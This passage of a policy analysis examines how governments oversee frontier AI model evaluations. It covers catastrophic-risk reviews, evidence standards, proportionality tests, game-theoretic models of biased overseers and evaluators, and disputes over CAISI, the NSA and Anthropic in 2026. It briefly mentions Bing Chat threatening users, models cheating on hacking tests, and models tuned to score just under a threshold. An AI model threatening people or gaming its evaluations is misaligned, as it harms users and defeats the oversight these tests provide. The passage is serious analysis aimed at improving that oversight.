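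He proposes that the president order a "Catastrophic Risk Review". Each agency would submit a plan for examining such risks within its area, and his draft order lists artificial intelligence among the risks. A working group convened by OIRA would take public comments and recommend new rules or laws within 300 days. It could also recommend spending on research where the evidence was too weak for a rule. The government would then update the review regularly.

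OIRA has prompted agencies to act before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent a dozen public "prompt letters" asking agencies to consider particular measures. Livermore thinks the most successful may have been one urging the Food and Drug Administration to require trans-fat labels on food. Under President Obama, OIRA coordinated a search for outdated rules, and agencies identified several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars.

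Livermore doesn't claim that these efforts were the best use of the agencies' time, since they may have delayed more valuable work. He warns that OIRA already has too few staff and would need more money. A review could not give an agency legal powers that Congress had withheld, but reviewers could ask why Executive Order 14409 created a classified test for hacking and none for biological weapons. That question doesn't arise when OIRA reviews only the rules that agencies send it.

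### How much evidence to demand before acting

Opponents of AI regulation often say the government should wait for better evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, he said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A group of 17 researchers has proposed that governments ask for strong evidence before adopting policies that would commit them heavily. Asking for such evidence is reasonable if a rule would be costly and hard to reverse.

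Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can prevent the government from ever obtaining that evidence. Developers know the most about their models but have little reason to publish bad news. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A duty to test and report would produce information that developers might otherwise avoid creating.

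The available evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure. Researchers can count offensive answers in a laboratory more easily than they can predict a change in how criminals work. Past success can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed in 1986, so a benefit-cost analysis that relied on its record would have underestimated the danger.

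Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more research to delay regulation. They also criticise the 17 researchers for not disclosing in their article that five of them had ties to technology companies. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The case for waiting depends on what the government would do in the meantime and how much acting now would cost.

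Their most useful distinction is between "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, and "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on releasing a model is substantive, while a duty to assess the model and report the results is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

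They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments and incident reports. In February 2025, they judged that the United States fully met only one, having an AI institute. No country or bloc they examined fully required independent risk assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea partly did.

This argument supports a duty to test much more strongly than a power to block releases, and it is stronger for tests that don't delay a release. Casper and colleagues say that making some companies register their models unnecessarily has a practically negligible cost, which is plausible for paperwork but would not be true of a 30-day wait.

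### A benefit-cost test for each release

An assessor under the FRONTIER Act would know far less than the developer about a model's likely benefits, and the developer would want to make those benefits look large. The flagged model in the earlier illustration would fail because its expected harm is $56 billion and its benefits are $10 billion. If the developer persuaded the assessor that the benefits were worth $60 billion, the model would pass, even though the safety test would be just as accurate.

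A benefit-cost review should measure a new model's benefit as its improvement over models that people can already use, which may be much smaller than the new model's revenue. A company that switches from one chatbot to a slightly better one gains only the difference. Estimating that difference takes skill in economics, which an assessor chosen for expertise in cyberattacks may not have.

The government could avoid this problem by weighing benefits and costs once, when it writes the rule and sets a limit on acceptable danger. Evaluators would then report how dangerous a model was without considering how much money it might make. However, the same limit would apply to models of very different value. A model that greatly speeds up medical research might be worth releasing at a level of risk that would be unacceptable for a minor upgrade. An overseer could allow exceptions in such cases and publish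 the reasons, while the evaluator continued to report only on danger.

### The European test of proportionality

EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains how the European Commission might apply this principle when it requires developers to evaluate their models. The article, published in *Science* in February, grew out of workshops held by the European AI Office.

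An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging this by whether the test is realistic, can detect meaningful differences between models, relates closely to the danger and follows good measurement practice. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one would be at least as effective. The burden includes the cost of designing and running the test, any disruption to the developer's business, and any access to sensitive parts of the model. The evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its value.

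They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the section of code that contains the fault. A model that fails even with this help probably can't carry out a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most weaknesses and gives the most reliable statistics, but appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the results were worrying.

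Giving the full review only to models flagged by a first test would save time on clearly weak models, but a dangerous model could escape the full review if the first test missed it. If the first test caught 90% of dangerous models and the full review caught 80% of those it received, the two together would catch only 72%. False alarms would also be rarer, because the regulator would hold back a safe model only if both tests flagged it. The first test has to draw out a model's abilities well, since nobody will look closely at a model that passes.

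Unlike OIRA's review, the European test applies to the evaluations a regulator requires, and it doesn't require anyone to put a monetary value on a catastrophe. Regulators have some discretion in complex technical cases, and a measure fails the balancing step only if its burden is clearly excessive. EU law also includes the precautionary principle, which Mougan and colleagues read as a strong reason to keep testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk. A regulator would therefore find it easier to defend a long evaluation of a worrying model in Europe than under a review that gave most weight to measurable costs.

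However, even with proportionality, a known cost is hard to compare with an uncertain benefit. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no established way to measure how much information an evaluation provides, or to decide when two evaluations are equally effective. They want test designers to publish the burden and effectiveness of their methods so that regulators can compare them. Until regulators can do that, a developer could argue that a cheaper test is just as good, and they would have little evidence to the contrary.

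## How an overseer's preferences change the assessment

A cabinet secretary who fears losing a technological race may release a model that most people would want held back. A security official who fears blame may do the opposite. Evaluators who report to such an official know which decision their overseer prefers, and this can change how hard they work and which mistakes they try to avoid.

The most useful theory comes from the study of regulation. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) analyse an agency that writes regulations and an overseer whose only power is to veto them. They had in mind American courts and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Their model doesn't include product testing, so only some of their results apply to AI evaluation.

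### An agency facing a veto

The model has two players, who move in this order:

1. The agency decides whether to propose a regulation.
2. If it proposes one, it chooses how much effort to put into two kinds of work. The overseer can observe one kind, such as holding hearings and compiling a detailed record. It can't observe the other, which might include checking that the scientific analysis is sound.
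3. The overseer considers the visible effort and accepts or rejects the regulation. If it rejects the regulation, the status quo continues.

Both players prefer a better regulation to a worse one, but they disagree about how good it must be to improve on the status quo. Only the agency bears the cost of the effort. If v is visible effort, h is hidden effort and Q(v, h) is the quality of the regulation, the overseer accepts when

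Q(v, h*(v)) ≥ q

Here q is the status quo's value to the overseer, and h*(v) is the hidden effort the overseer expects from an agency that has put in v. This expectation is correct because the overseer knows the agency's costs.

Hidden effort can't influence the overseer's decision. The agency therefore does hidden work only as long as the improvement in the regulation is worth the effort to the agency. When it has to do more visible work, each further hour becomes more burdensome, so it cuts back on hidden work.

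The paper has no numerical example, but the following one fits its assumptions. Suppose quality is 8(√v + √h) and the agency's cost is (v + h)².

| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost to the agency | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Overseer requires quality of 18 | 2.45 | 0.47 | 18 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Same requirement, all effort visible | 1.27 | 1.27 | 18 | 6.4 | 11.6 |

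The overseer gets a better regulation because total effort rises from 2 to 2.92. But the agency more than doubles its visible work and halves its hidden work. It spends 8.5 on a result that a better mix of work would have produced for 6.4.

An overseer may have no effect on the agency, lead it to do more work, or deter it from proposing anything. Suppose the status quo is worth 9 to the agency, and the agency would reach a quality of 16 without an overseer. Requiring 16 or less then changes nothing. If the overseer requires between 16 and about 18.2, the agency does the extra work. Beyond that, meeting the requirement would leave the agency with less than 9, so it proposes nothing. Both sides may lose as a result. If the overseer required 18.3 and could see all the work, the effort of meeting the requirement would reduce the agency's payoff by 6.8, but the agency would still be better off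 than with the status quo.

The overseer would like to require more than it does, but it can't credibly threaten to reject regulations that fall short. This is because the agency knows that once it proposes a regulation, the overseer will accept anything it likes at least as much as the status quo.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, an agency would rather show its work than hide it and do less, because it could then satisfy the overseer more easily. In their example, making all effort visible would raise the agency's net value from 9.5 to 11.6. The overseer may be unable to see the work because it lacks the expertise to judge it, or because the agency lacks the resources to document it.

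### Slack and drift

Whether the overseer helps the public depends on what is wrong with the agency. One possible fault is slack, which means doing less work than the public would want. Another is drift, which means pursuing goals that differ from the public's.

In the case of slack, the public agrees with the agency about the value of the status quo, and the agency's effort takes nothing from the public because the alternative is leisure. The public does best with an overseer who is more sceptical of regulation than the public is. In the example, requiring 18 instead of accepting 16 gives the public a better regulation. But if the overseer requires a little more than 18.2, the agency gives up and the public is left with a status quo worth 9. The best overseer is as demanding as possible without making the agency give up, so a small misjudgement can leave the public much worse off.

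Under drift, the public agrees with the overseer that the status quo is worth 18, and the agency's effort uses up resources that the public needs elsewhere. The public gets 12 (16 minus 4) without an overseer and only 9.5 (18 minus 8.5) with one. The overseer helps only by demanding so much that the agency gives up, which leaves the public with the status quo, worth 18. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that when drift is the only problem, the public would do at least as well by banning the regulation or removing the overseer, depending on the case. Much the same holds when the value the public places on the status quo is between the agency's and the overseer's.

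### Which results apply to AI evaluation

Outsiders can count test runs and pages more easily than they can judge the less visible work of elicitation. An official who demands more proof of diligence may therefore lead evaluators to do more runs and write longer reports but spend less time on elicitation.

To reach this result, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson assume that visible work makes hidden work neither more nor less productive. Their conclusions survive moderate changes to that assumption. But if visible work makes hidden work much more productive, requiring visible work can also increase hidden work. Unlike a minimum page count, a requirement to keep complete records of every run might have this effect, because good records make it easier to study why a model failed.

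In the 2007 model, a veto preserves the status quo, so a sceptical overseer could have opposite effects under different laws. If a developer needs approval to release an AI model, the status quo is that it stays off the market, and a sceptical overseer blocks more releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, the AI model is already on sale, so a sceptical overseer leaves a greater number of dangerous models available.

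OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no veto, so an overseer's preferences would matter less, but evaluators would also feel none of the pressure that a veto creates.

Evaluators with a legal duty to test can't decline to do so, as an agency can decline to write a regulation, but they can do the minimum. If they expect the overseer to ignore a careful assessment, they may run a standard set of tests and move on to a model where their work could make a difference.

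The result on slack is less encouraging for AI because it assumes that the agency's extra effort costs the public nothing. That is roughly true of a few more hours from salaried staff, but extra weeks of testing delay a useful model, which costs about $0.7 billion a month in the worked example. A demanding overseer is more likely to help the public if evaluators can respond by working more carefully without taking longer.

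AI evaluation also differs from the 2007 model because a better test has no value if the overseer would make the same decision whatever the result. In that model, better work produces a better regulation, which benefits everyone who lives under it.

### A biased overseer in the worked example

In the worked example, a model brings $10 billion in benefits and causes $400 billion in harm if it is dangerous, as 2% of models are. The test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Now suppose that the overseer multiplies the harm by a weight, w. The public's weight is 1. An overseer with a weight of 0.1 treats the harm as $40 billion, and one with a weight of 10 treats it as $4 trillion. Because the public's break-even point is 2.5%, the overseer approves a model when

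probability of danger < 2.5% ÷ w

Officials can give harm a low weight for several reasons. Some believe that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI, a view Abiri (2025) criticises in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. An official may also think that a rival will cause the harm anyway. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a model of competition between AI developers, co-written by Bueno de Mesquita, in which companies may keep racing even when they expect a bad outcome, because they would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part. A government could reason the same way about foreign developers.

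Other officials weigh risk heavily. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that companies can usually offer only probabilistic assurances, for example that few people will get around a model's safeguards. He thinks this leaves more risk than an intelligence official will tolerate.

The table shows what different overseers would decide. A flagged model has a 14.0% chance of being dangerous, and a model that passes has a 0.45% chance. The last column shows how much the test is worth to each overseer, using that overseer's own weight.

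| Weight on harm | Approves below | Models released | Value to the public per model | Value of the test to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | All | $2bn | Nothing |
| 0.25 | 10% | Those that pass | $7.26bn | $0.46bn |
| 1 | 2.5% | Those that pass | $7.26bn | $5.26bn |
| 4 | 0.63% | Those that pass | $7.26bn | $2.46bn |
| 10 | 0.25% | None | Zero | Nothing |

Any overseer with a weight between about 0.18 and 5.5 makes the same decisions as the public would, so even a fairly large bias may leave the release decision unchanged. Outside that range, the test result doesn't affect the overseer's decision. A lenient overseer with a weight of 0.1 releases even flagged models, and a strict one with a weight of 10 holds back even models that pass.

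A milder bias can still matter if the overseer controls the evaluator's time or budget. The overseer with a weight of 0.25 follows the test result but values the test at only $460 million, less than the cost of a month's delay. This overseer would therefore refuse to wait a month for a test worth $5.26 billion to the public.

### How bias directs the evaluator's effort

Evaluators can respond to a biased overseer by improving the test. The lenient overseer will block a flagged model only if the model has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous. If the test flags 80% of dangerous models, its false-alarm rate must be below about 4.9% to meet that threshold. If the evaluators reduce the rate from 10% to 4%, a flagged model has a 29% chance of being dangerous, and the overseer blocks it. The value to the public rises from $2 billion to $7.85 billion per model, before subtracting the cost of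 the better test.

Even when a model passes the test, the strict overseer will approve it only if its chance of being dangerous is below 0.25%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the test needs a sensitivity of at least 89% to meet that limit. If the evaluators raise the sensitivity to 95%, a model that passes has a 0.11% chance of being dangerous, and the overseer approves it. The value to the public rises from zero to $8.43 billion, again not counting the cost of the better test.

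Improving the test in the other direction would not change either overseer's decisions. The lenient overseer would still release flagged models even if the test caught every dangerous one, as long as the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, and the strict overseer would still reject models that passed even if the test never flagged a safe one, as long as the sensitivity stayed at 80%.

An overseer's bias leads evaluators to focus on catching one kind of error. Evaluators with a lenient overseer have a reason to double-check each alarm, for example by checking whether a model cheated on a hacking task or whether its attack would work against a defended network. Those with a strict overseer have a reason to search harder for dangers, with more attempts, larger computing budgets and better instructions.

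A biased overseer can give evaluators a strong incentive to make the assessment more accurate. Suppose the evaluators want what the public wants but would rather avoid extra work. Cutting false alarms to 4% would add $0.59 billion to the public value of each model with an unbiased overseer, but $5.85 billion with the lenient one, because the lenient overseer would otherwise ignore the assessment. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would add $1.17 billion with an unbiased overseer and $8.43 billion with the strict one.

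This resembles the 2007 result on slack. An unbiased overseer accepts the original test, so evaluators who dislike extra work stop there, and the public gets $7.26 billion. A biased overseer might push them to improve the test, but if they can't improve it enough, the public gets only $2 billion or nothing. For the public to gain on average from a biased overseer, the chance that evaluators improve the test enough would have to be at least 90% if the overseer is lenient and 86% if the overseer is strict.

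Even those figures exclude the cost of the better test. With the lenient overseer, the public is $0.59 billion better off than with an unbiased one, but an extra month of delay would cancel that gain. With the strict overseer, the gain is $1.17 billion, and about seven weeks of delay would cancel it. Evaluators may also stop improving the test as soon as the overseer is satisfied. If they raised its sensitivity only to 89%, the $1.17 billion gain would fall to about $0.7 billion.

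The more extreme an overseer's weight, the more accurate the test must be to affect the decision. An overseer with a weight of 20 would require a sensitivity of 94.5%, and one with a weight of 50 would require 97.8%. An overseer with a weight of 0.05 would block a flagged model only if the false-alarm rate was below 1.6%. An overseer with a weight below 0.025 would release a model that everyone knew to be dangerous, so no test could help.

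Evaluators are more likely to succeed in improving their tests for hacking than their tests for loss of control, which they can't yet measure well. A strict overseer might therefore lead them to improve the hacking tests but do only token work on loss of control.

### Evaluators who disagree with the overseer

The calculation assumed that the overseer and the evaluators agreed on how common dangerous models are and differed only in how much they cared about harm. They may instead want the same thing but disagree about the facts. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) examines how such a disagreement affects an adviser's work.

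In one model, a decision-maker has to choose a number, such as how strict a safeguard should be, and the best choice depends on something unknown. An adviser can look for evidence about it. Searching harder makes success more likely but is a greater burden on the adviser. An adviser who finds evidence can disclose it or withhold it, but can't falsify it. The decision-maker then chooses the number.

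Disagreement makes the adviser work harder for two reasons. One is persuasion. The adviser believes that the decision-maker is wrong and expects evidence to bring the decision closer to the adviser's own view. If everyone sees whatever evidence turns up, the adviser's gain from finding some is

(reduction in uncertainty) + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

Here μ is the gap between the two people's initial opinions, and the weight ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evidence moves each person from their initial opinion. Suppose ρ is one half and the reduction in uncertainty is worth 0.5. An adviser who initially agrees with the decision-maker gains 0.5 from finding evidence, while one whose initial opinion differs by 1 gains 1.25.

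The other reason applies when only the adviser sees the evidence. The decision-maker suspects that an adviser who reports nothing may be hiding something inconvenient, so moves the decision away from the adviser's view. The adviser therefore works harder to avoid having nothing to report.

The suspicion is justified, because disagreeing with the overseer also makes an evaluator less candid. If an evaluator thinks a model needs stricter safeguards than the overseer does, the evaluator will withhold mildly reassuring evidence, because it would lead the overseer to relax the safeguards more than the evaluator thinks wise. But the evaluator will disclose very reassuring evidence, because it persuades the evaluator too that the safeguards can be relaxed.

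Che and Kartik prove that a small difference of opinion with an adviser is better for the decision-maker than none, because the adviser works harder and the loss of candour is negligible. They don't show that a large difference is better still. A decision-maker who is unsure of the adviser's competence may take very surprising evidence as a sign of incompetence. An adviser with extreme views would expect this and have less reason to look for evidence.

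A difference in preferences is less useful than a difference in beliefs. An adviser who wants a higher number than the decision-maker does not expect the evidence to favour it, so has no reason to work harder to persuade. In one numerical example, the decision-maker at first did worse as the adviser's preferences diverged, and did better than with a like-minded adviser only once the difference was large. In theory, opposite differences in beliefs and preferences can cancel out. An evaluator who expected models to be more dangerous than the overseer did, but was more willing to accept risk, could have a strong reason to investigate and none to hide the result.

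Releasing a model is usually a yes-or-no decision. Che and Kartik describe related work on such decisions by Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv, who studied juries and found that the most useful juror was often one strongly biased against the verdict the decision-maker would otherwise choose. Such a juror already dislikes that verdict, so from their point of view new information can only improve the outcome.

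The worked example shows the same effect. Without a test, an unbiased overseer would release every model, because the 2% chance of danger is below the 2.5% threshold. An evaluator who agreed with the 2% figure would value the test at $5.26 billion per model, and one who put it at 4% would value the test at $11.5 billion. One who put it at 0.2% would expect the test to do more harm than good, since it would mostly hold back safe models. If the overseer instead blocked every model by default, this last evaluator would value the test most.

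Evaluators who disagree with the overseer's default decision therefore have the strongest reason to test well, but they may also have a reason to mislead. An evaluator who thought that more than about 10% of models were dangerous would want a model held back even after it passed. If the law required a completed assessment before release, this evaluator could block the release by calling the result inconclusive.

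*Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (Bubb and Warren, 2014) applies a similar idea to American government. In their theory, presidents appoint agency heads with more extreme views than their own because such people put more effort into gathering information. Presidents then have an official whose views are closer to their own review the agency's decisions. An AI mandate might pair unusually worried evaluators with a more moderate overseer. But the theory also predicts that review makes extreme appointments more attractive, so policy swings further when power changes hands.

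### Hidden preferences, repeated decisions and dishonest reports

These theories assume that evaluators know what the overseer wants. Suppose instead that they think the overseer is equally likely to have a weight of 0.1 or 10, perhaps because an election is coming. Suppose also that they can improve only one error rate. If they cut false alarms to 4%, the average value to the public is $3.9 billion, because the strict overseer still approves nothing. If they raise the sensitivity to 95%, the average is $5.2 billion, because the lenient overseer still releases everything. Both figures are well below the $7.26 billion that an unbiased overseer would achieve with the original test.

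Overseers can also be mistaken about the people they oversee. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) studies this problem in a theoretical model, using Congress's oversight of a president as one example. An overseer's mistaken beliefs may push a politician from the opposing party to work harder, but voters may end up better or worse off. Evaluators who face unfair suspicion might likewise work harder without producing better assessments, particularly if they spend the extra time defending themselves.

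The 2007 model and Che and Kartik's both cover a single decision. In practice, an overseer deals with the same evaluators many times. An overseer who rejected a few weak assessments might gain a reputation for high standards, which would make a demand for better work credible. But evaluators can't redesign a test like the hardened cyber range, which AISI took five months to build, every time a new official arrives. If they spend a year reducing false alarms for a lenient overseer, a strict successor may have little use for the results.

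Honesty is the most doubtful assumption. In the 2007 model, the overseer sees visible effort accurately, and in Che and Kartik's model, advisers can hide evidence but not invent it. AI evaluators can produce a misleading result without hiding or inventing evidence, by giving an AI model poor instructions and truthfully reporting that it failed.

A biased overseer also gives well-meaning evaluators a reason to lie. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 80%, but the evaluators tell the strict overseer it is 95%. If the overseer believes them and approves the models that pass, the public gets $7.26 billion instead of nothing. Telling the lenient overseer that the false-alarm rate is 4% would raise the value to the public from $2 billion to $7.26 billion. Either lie would help the public in the short run, but an overseer who discovered it would have good reason to distrust later warnings.

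Penalties can make honest reports more likely. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates companies that make declarations about their AI systems to obtain certification. In the simulation, the share of truthful declarations rose from 2% with no penalty for inaccuracy to 91% with the largest penalty, and the share of cases that ended in an unsupported certification fell from 46% to 0.2%. Penalties fail if a company controls the judgement of whether its declaration was accurate, so someone independent has to make that judgement. For the same reason, neither the evaluators nor a biased overseer should be the only judge of whether a test was accurate.

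### Remedies

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson favour overseers with more expertise. An overseer who could recognise good elicitation would not have to rely on the number of test runs, so evaluators could put their effort where it was most useful. The overseer would need to know enough to judge a test but would not need to be able to design one. But hiring experts costs money, and the overseer then has to supervise them. Overseers with different skills could each check part of the work, but this would cost more.

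*Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* suggests that more money and staff for oversight would help correct mistaken beliefs. But expertise would not remove a difference in values, so a lenient overseer who understood the test perfectly would still release a model with a 14% chance of being dangerous.

A second remedy is to make it easier for evaluators to show their work. If agencies already want to reveal their effort, as the 2007 model implies, forcing them to do so adds little, but better tools and standard formats could help a lot. Evaluators could publish their error rates on models with planted faults, or use software that summarises long runs. An overseer could then check the quality of the work directly.

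Che and Kartik's model suggests that compulsory disclosure still has a role. Agencies in the 2007 model want to show their effort, but advisers who disagree with a decision-maker want to hide some of their findings. A mandate could make it easy for evaluators to document their methods while requiring them to hand over every result. Evaluators who couldn't hide results would no longer have to work harder to avoid suspicion, but they would still want to persuade, so much of the benefit of disagreement would remain.

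Giving the evaluators the final decision would prevent a biased overseer from ignoring them. Che and Kartik warn that this can make advisers complacent, because they no longer have to persuade anyone. The same could happen to the NSA, whose recommendations would generally bind developers under the American AI Security Act. But complacency may be the smaller problem if the overseer is extreme. If complacency reduced the test's sensitivity to 50%, unbiased evaluators would still achieve $4.92 billion per model, compared with $2 billion or nothing under the two extreme overseers. If the evaluators had drifted from the public's goals, giving them the final decision would make matters worse.

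A published threshold would limit the overseer's discretion more directly. Suppose the law required the overseer to block any model with more than a 2.5% chance of being dangerous and to approve the rest. With the original test, even the two extreme overseers would have to make the decisions the public wanted, worth $7.26 billion per model. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) similarly recommends that the US defence and homeland security departments set acceptable failure rates in advance for the AI models they buy, and compare test results with those rates.

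Such a commitment could also make the overseer's threat credible. An overseer could announce that it would accept only tests with a sensitivity of at least 90% on planted models. Evaluators would believe this if the law gave the overseer no choice, and they would have a reason to improve even if the overseer were unbiased. The standard would have to be achievable, because evaluators who could never meet it might stop trying.

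The threshold would probably be a test score, since nobody can measure a model's probability of danger directly. Developers might then adjust a model until it scored just under the limit, where many of Gujarat's false pollution readings also fell. When evaluators replaced old tasks, someone would have to decide how scores on the new tasks compared with scores on the old ones. A lenient overseer who made that decision could weaken the standard without changing the published limit.

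Favouritism is harder when an official sets the threshold before seeing any results, because the official doesn't know which company it will affect. But setting it early constrains the official very little if they can waive it afterwards. A law could allow waivers for unusual models but require a written reason and a second official's consent. It could also delay any change to the threshold until models already under review have received their decisions.

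## Political control of AI evaluation in practice

In the worked example, everyone knew how much weight the overseer gave to harm, but nobody can observe this about a real official. When an official blocks a model or changes a test, outsiders have to work out whether the official was biased or had information they lack.

An overseer of AI tests can fail to serve the public interest by favouring release, favouring restriction, or testing for the wrong thing. Honest officials sometimes act in ways that resemble each of these failures.

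| Departure | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation of similar conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring release | Officials soften findings, cut a test short after a bad early result, or clear flagged models without giving reasons | Good safeguards may make a capable model safe enough, or delay may cost more than the expected harm |
| Favouring restriction | Officials block a model without a test result, or treat one developer more strictly than another with a similar model | Officials may have secret intelligence, or the other developer may have better safeguards |
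| Testing for the wrong thing | The test leaves out a serious danger that evaluators can measure, or includes something unrelated to safety | Another agency may cover the missing danger, or officials may have started with the most urgent one |

A single decision rarely shows which explanation is right, so comparing similar cases is more informative. If officials blocked only one of two models with the same test results, they would need to explain why. Outsiders can make such comparisons only if they know the results and the decisions, and in 2026 the US government published few of either.

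### The removal of CAISI's director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he lasted only four days. According to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided on a different direction. His replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from the first Trump administration.

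The reason for Burns's departure is less certain. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports that the White House intervened, and that some people attributed this partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic.

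A director who would have to judge his former employer's models is a reasonable concern. But officials could have considered this before they appointed him, or kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. They might also have wanted a director with more government experience, which Fall had. Even if hostility to Anthropic was the reason, it would still be unclear whether the White House wanted more lenient or stricter tests.

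Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration didn't say why. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks. It hadn't done so by early November, when the Associated Press reported that the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, was still running both organizations.

The same report contained a more direct sign of political control. Two anonymous former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. Neither former official is reported to have described a changed finding. Drafts that differed from the final assessments without a technical reason would be much stronger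 evidence of interference than a change in who reports to whom.

### Secret reports and an unpublished framework

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models privately. Some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

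The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so three of the companies the framework was meant to check knew more about it than the public did.

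According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't check whether the review benefited public safety.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents.

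The security case for some secrecy is strong. If test questions were published, developers could train their models to pass them. A question about breaking into a power station might also reveal a weakness that the owners haven't fixed, or a technique that the NSA uses. A foreign intelligence service could use even a published score to work out which model was most worth stealing.

These reasons apply to the questions, the detailed results and perhaps the threshold, but much less to the names of the officials who decide or the number of models they reviewed and flagged. AISI published its Zero Energy results, including the test's weaknesses, without releasing everything an attacker would need. The US government could publish yearly totals and explain its procedure while keeping the test secret.

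Secrecy also makes an honest overseer look worse. If the government has good reasons for its decisions, a record that Congress or a court could inspect would help show that.

### The NSA's double role

Under the executive order, the director of the NSA sets the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model" and decides which models have reached it. Mingyan Liu argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that this leaves no outsider who could catch a mistake.

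The arrangement makes practical sense because the NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks, its staff can work with secret material, and using one agency is quicker than using two. But a director could spare a particular model by raising the threshold slightly instead of overruling the test, or lower the threshold to bring in a model from a company the administration disliked. None of the reports describes a director doing either, but few people would be able to notice because the threshold is classified.

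The damage would be limited under the present order because developers take part voluntarily and the designation leads only to a request for early access. The damage would be greater if approval became compulsory. The American AI Security Act would partly separate the two jobs by having the Commerce Department write the regulations.

The choice of which models to review could lead evaluators to test the wrong thing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the framework would leave out some lower-cost models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall an open model after release, so if a cheap one became highly capable, the exemption would remove the check where it was most useful. The innocent explanation for the exemption is that cheaper models are usually weaker and their developers are least able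 to absorb a delay. A threshold based only on capability would still exempt weak models, whatever they cost, but would cover a cheap model that became highly capable.

### Who gets a model early

The executive order also lets government agencies help choose the "trusted partners" that get a powerful model before its wider release. Early access is valuable because a bank could protect itself a month before its rivals, and a security company could use the time to build a better product.

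Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that the government could use this power against companies in conflict with it. There are no public criteria for trusted partners, so a rejected company couldn't easily tell whether officials had excluded it for security or political reasons.

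But the government has a real security interest in the choice of partners. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said that Anthropic had made its Mythos model available to an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. If that is correct, an official check on partners might have prevented a serious mistake. This is a good reason to screen partners, but not to keep the screening criteria secret.

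### Anthropic's disputes with the government

Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the company's technology. ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June.

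The Pentagon could reasonably hesitate to depend on a supplier that might refuse an important use, but it could have bought from someone else. The label also affected contractors, which makes it look more like a punishment, although a contractor's software can end up in military systems too. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the label followed a test of how dangerous Anthropic's models were. The dispute matters for evaluation because other parts of the same government were assessing those models.

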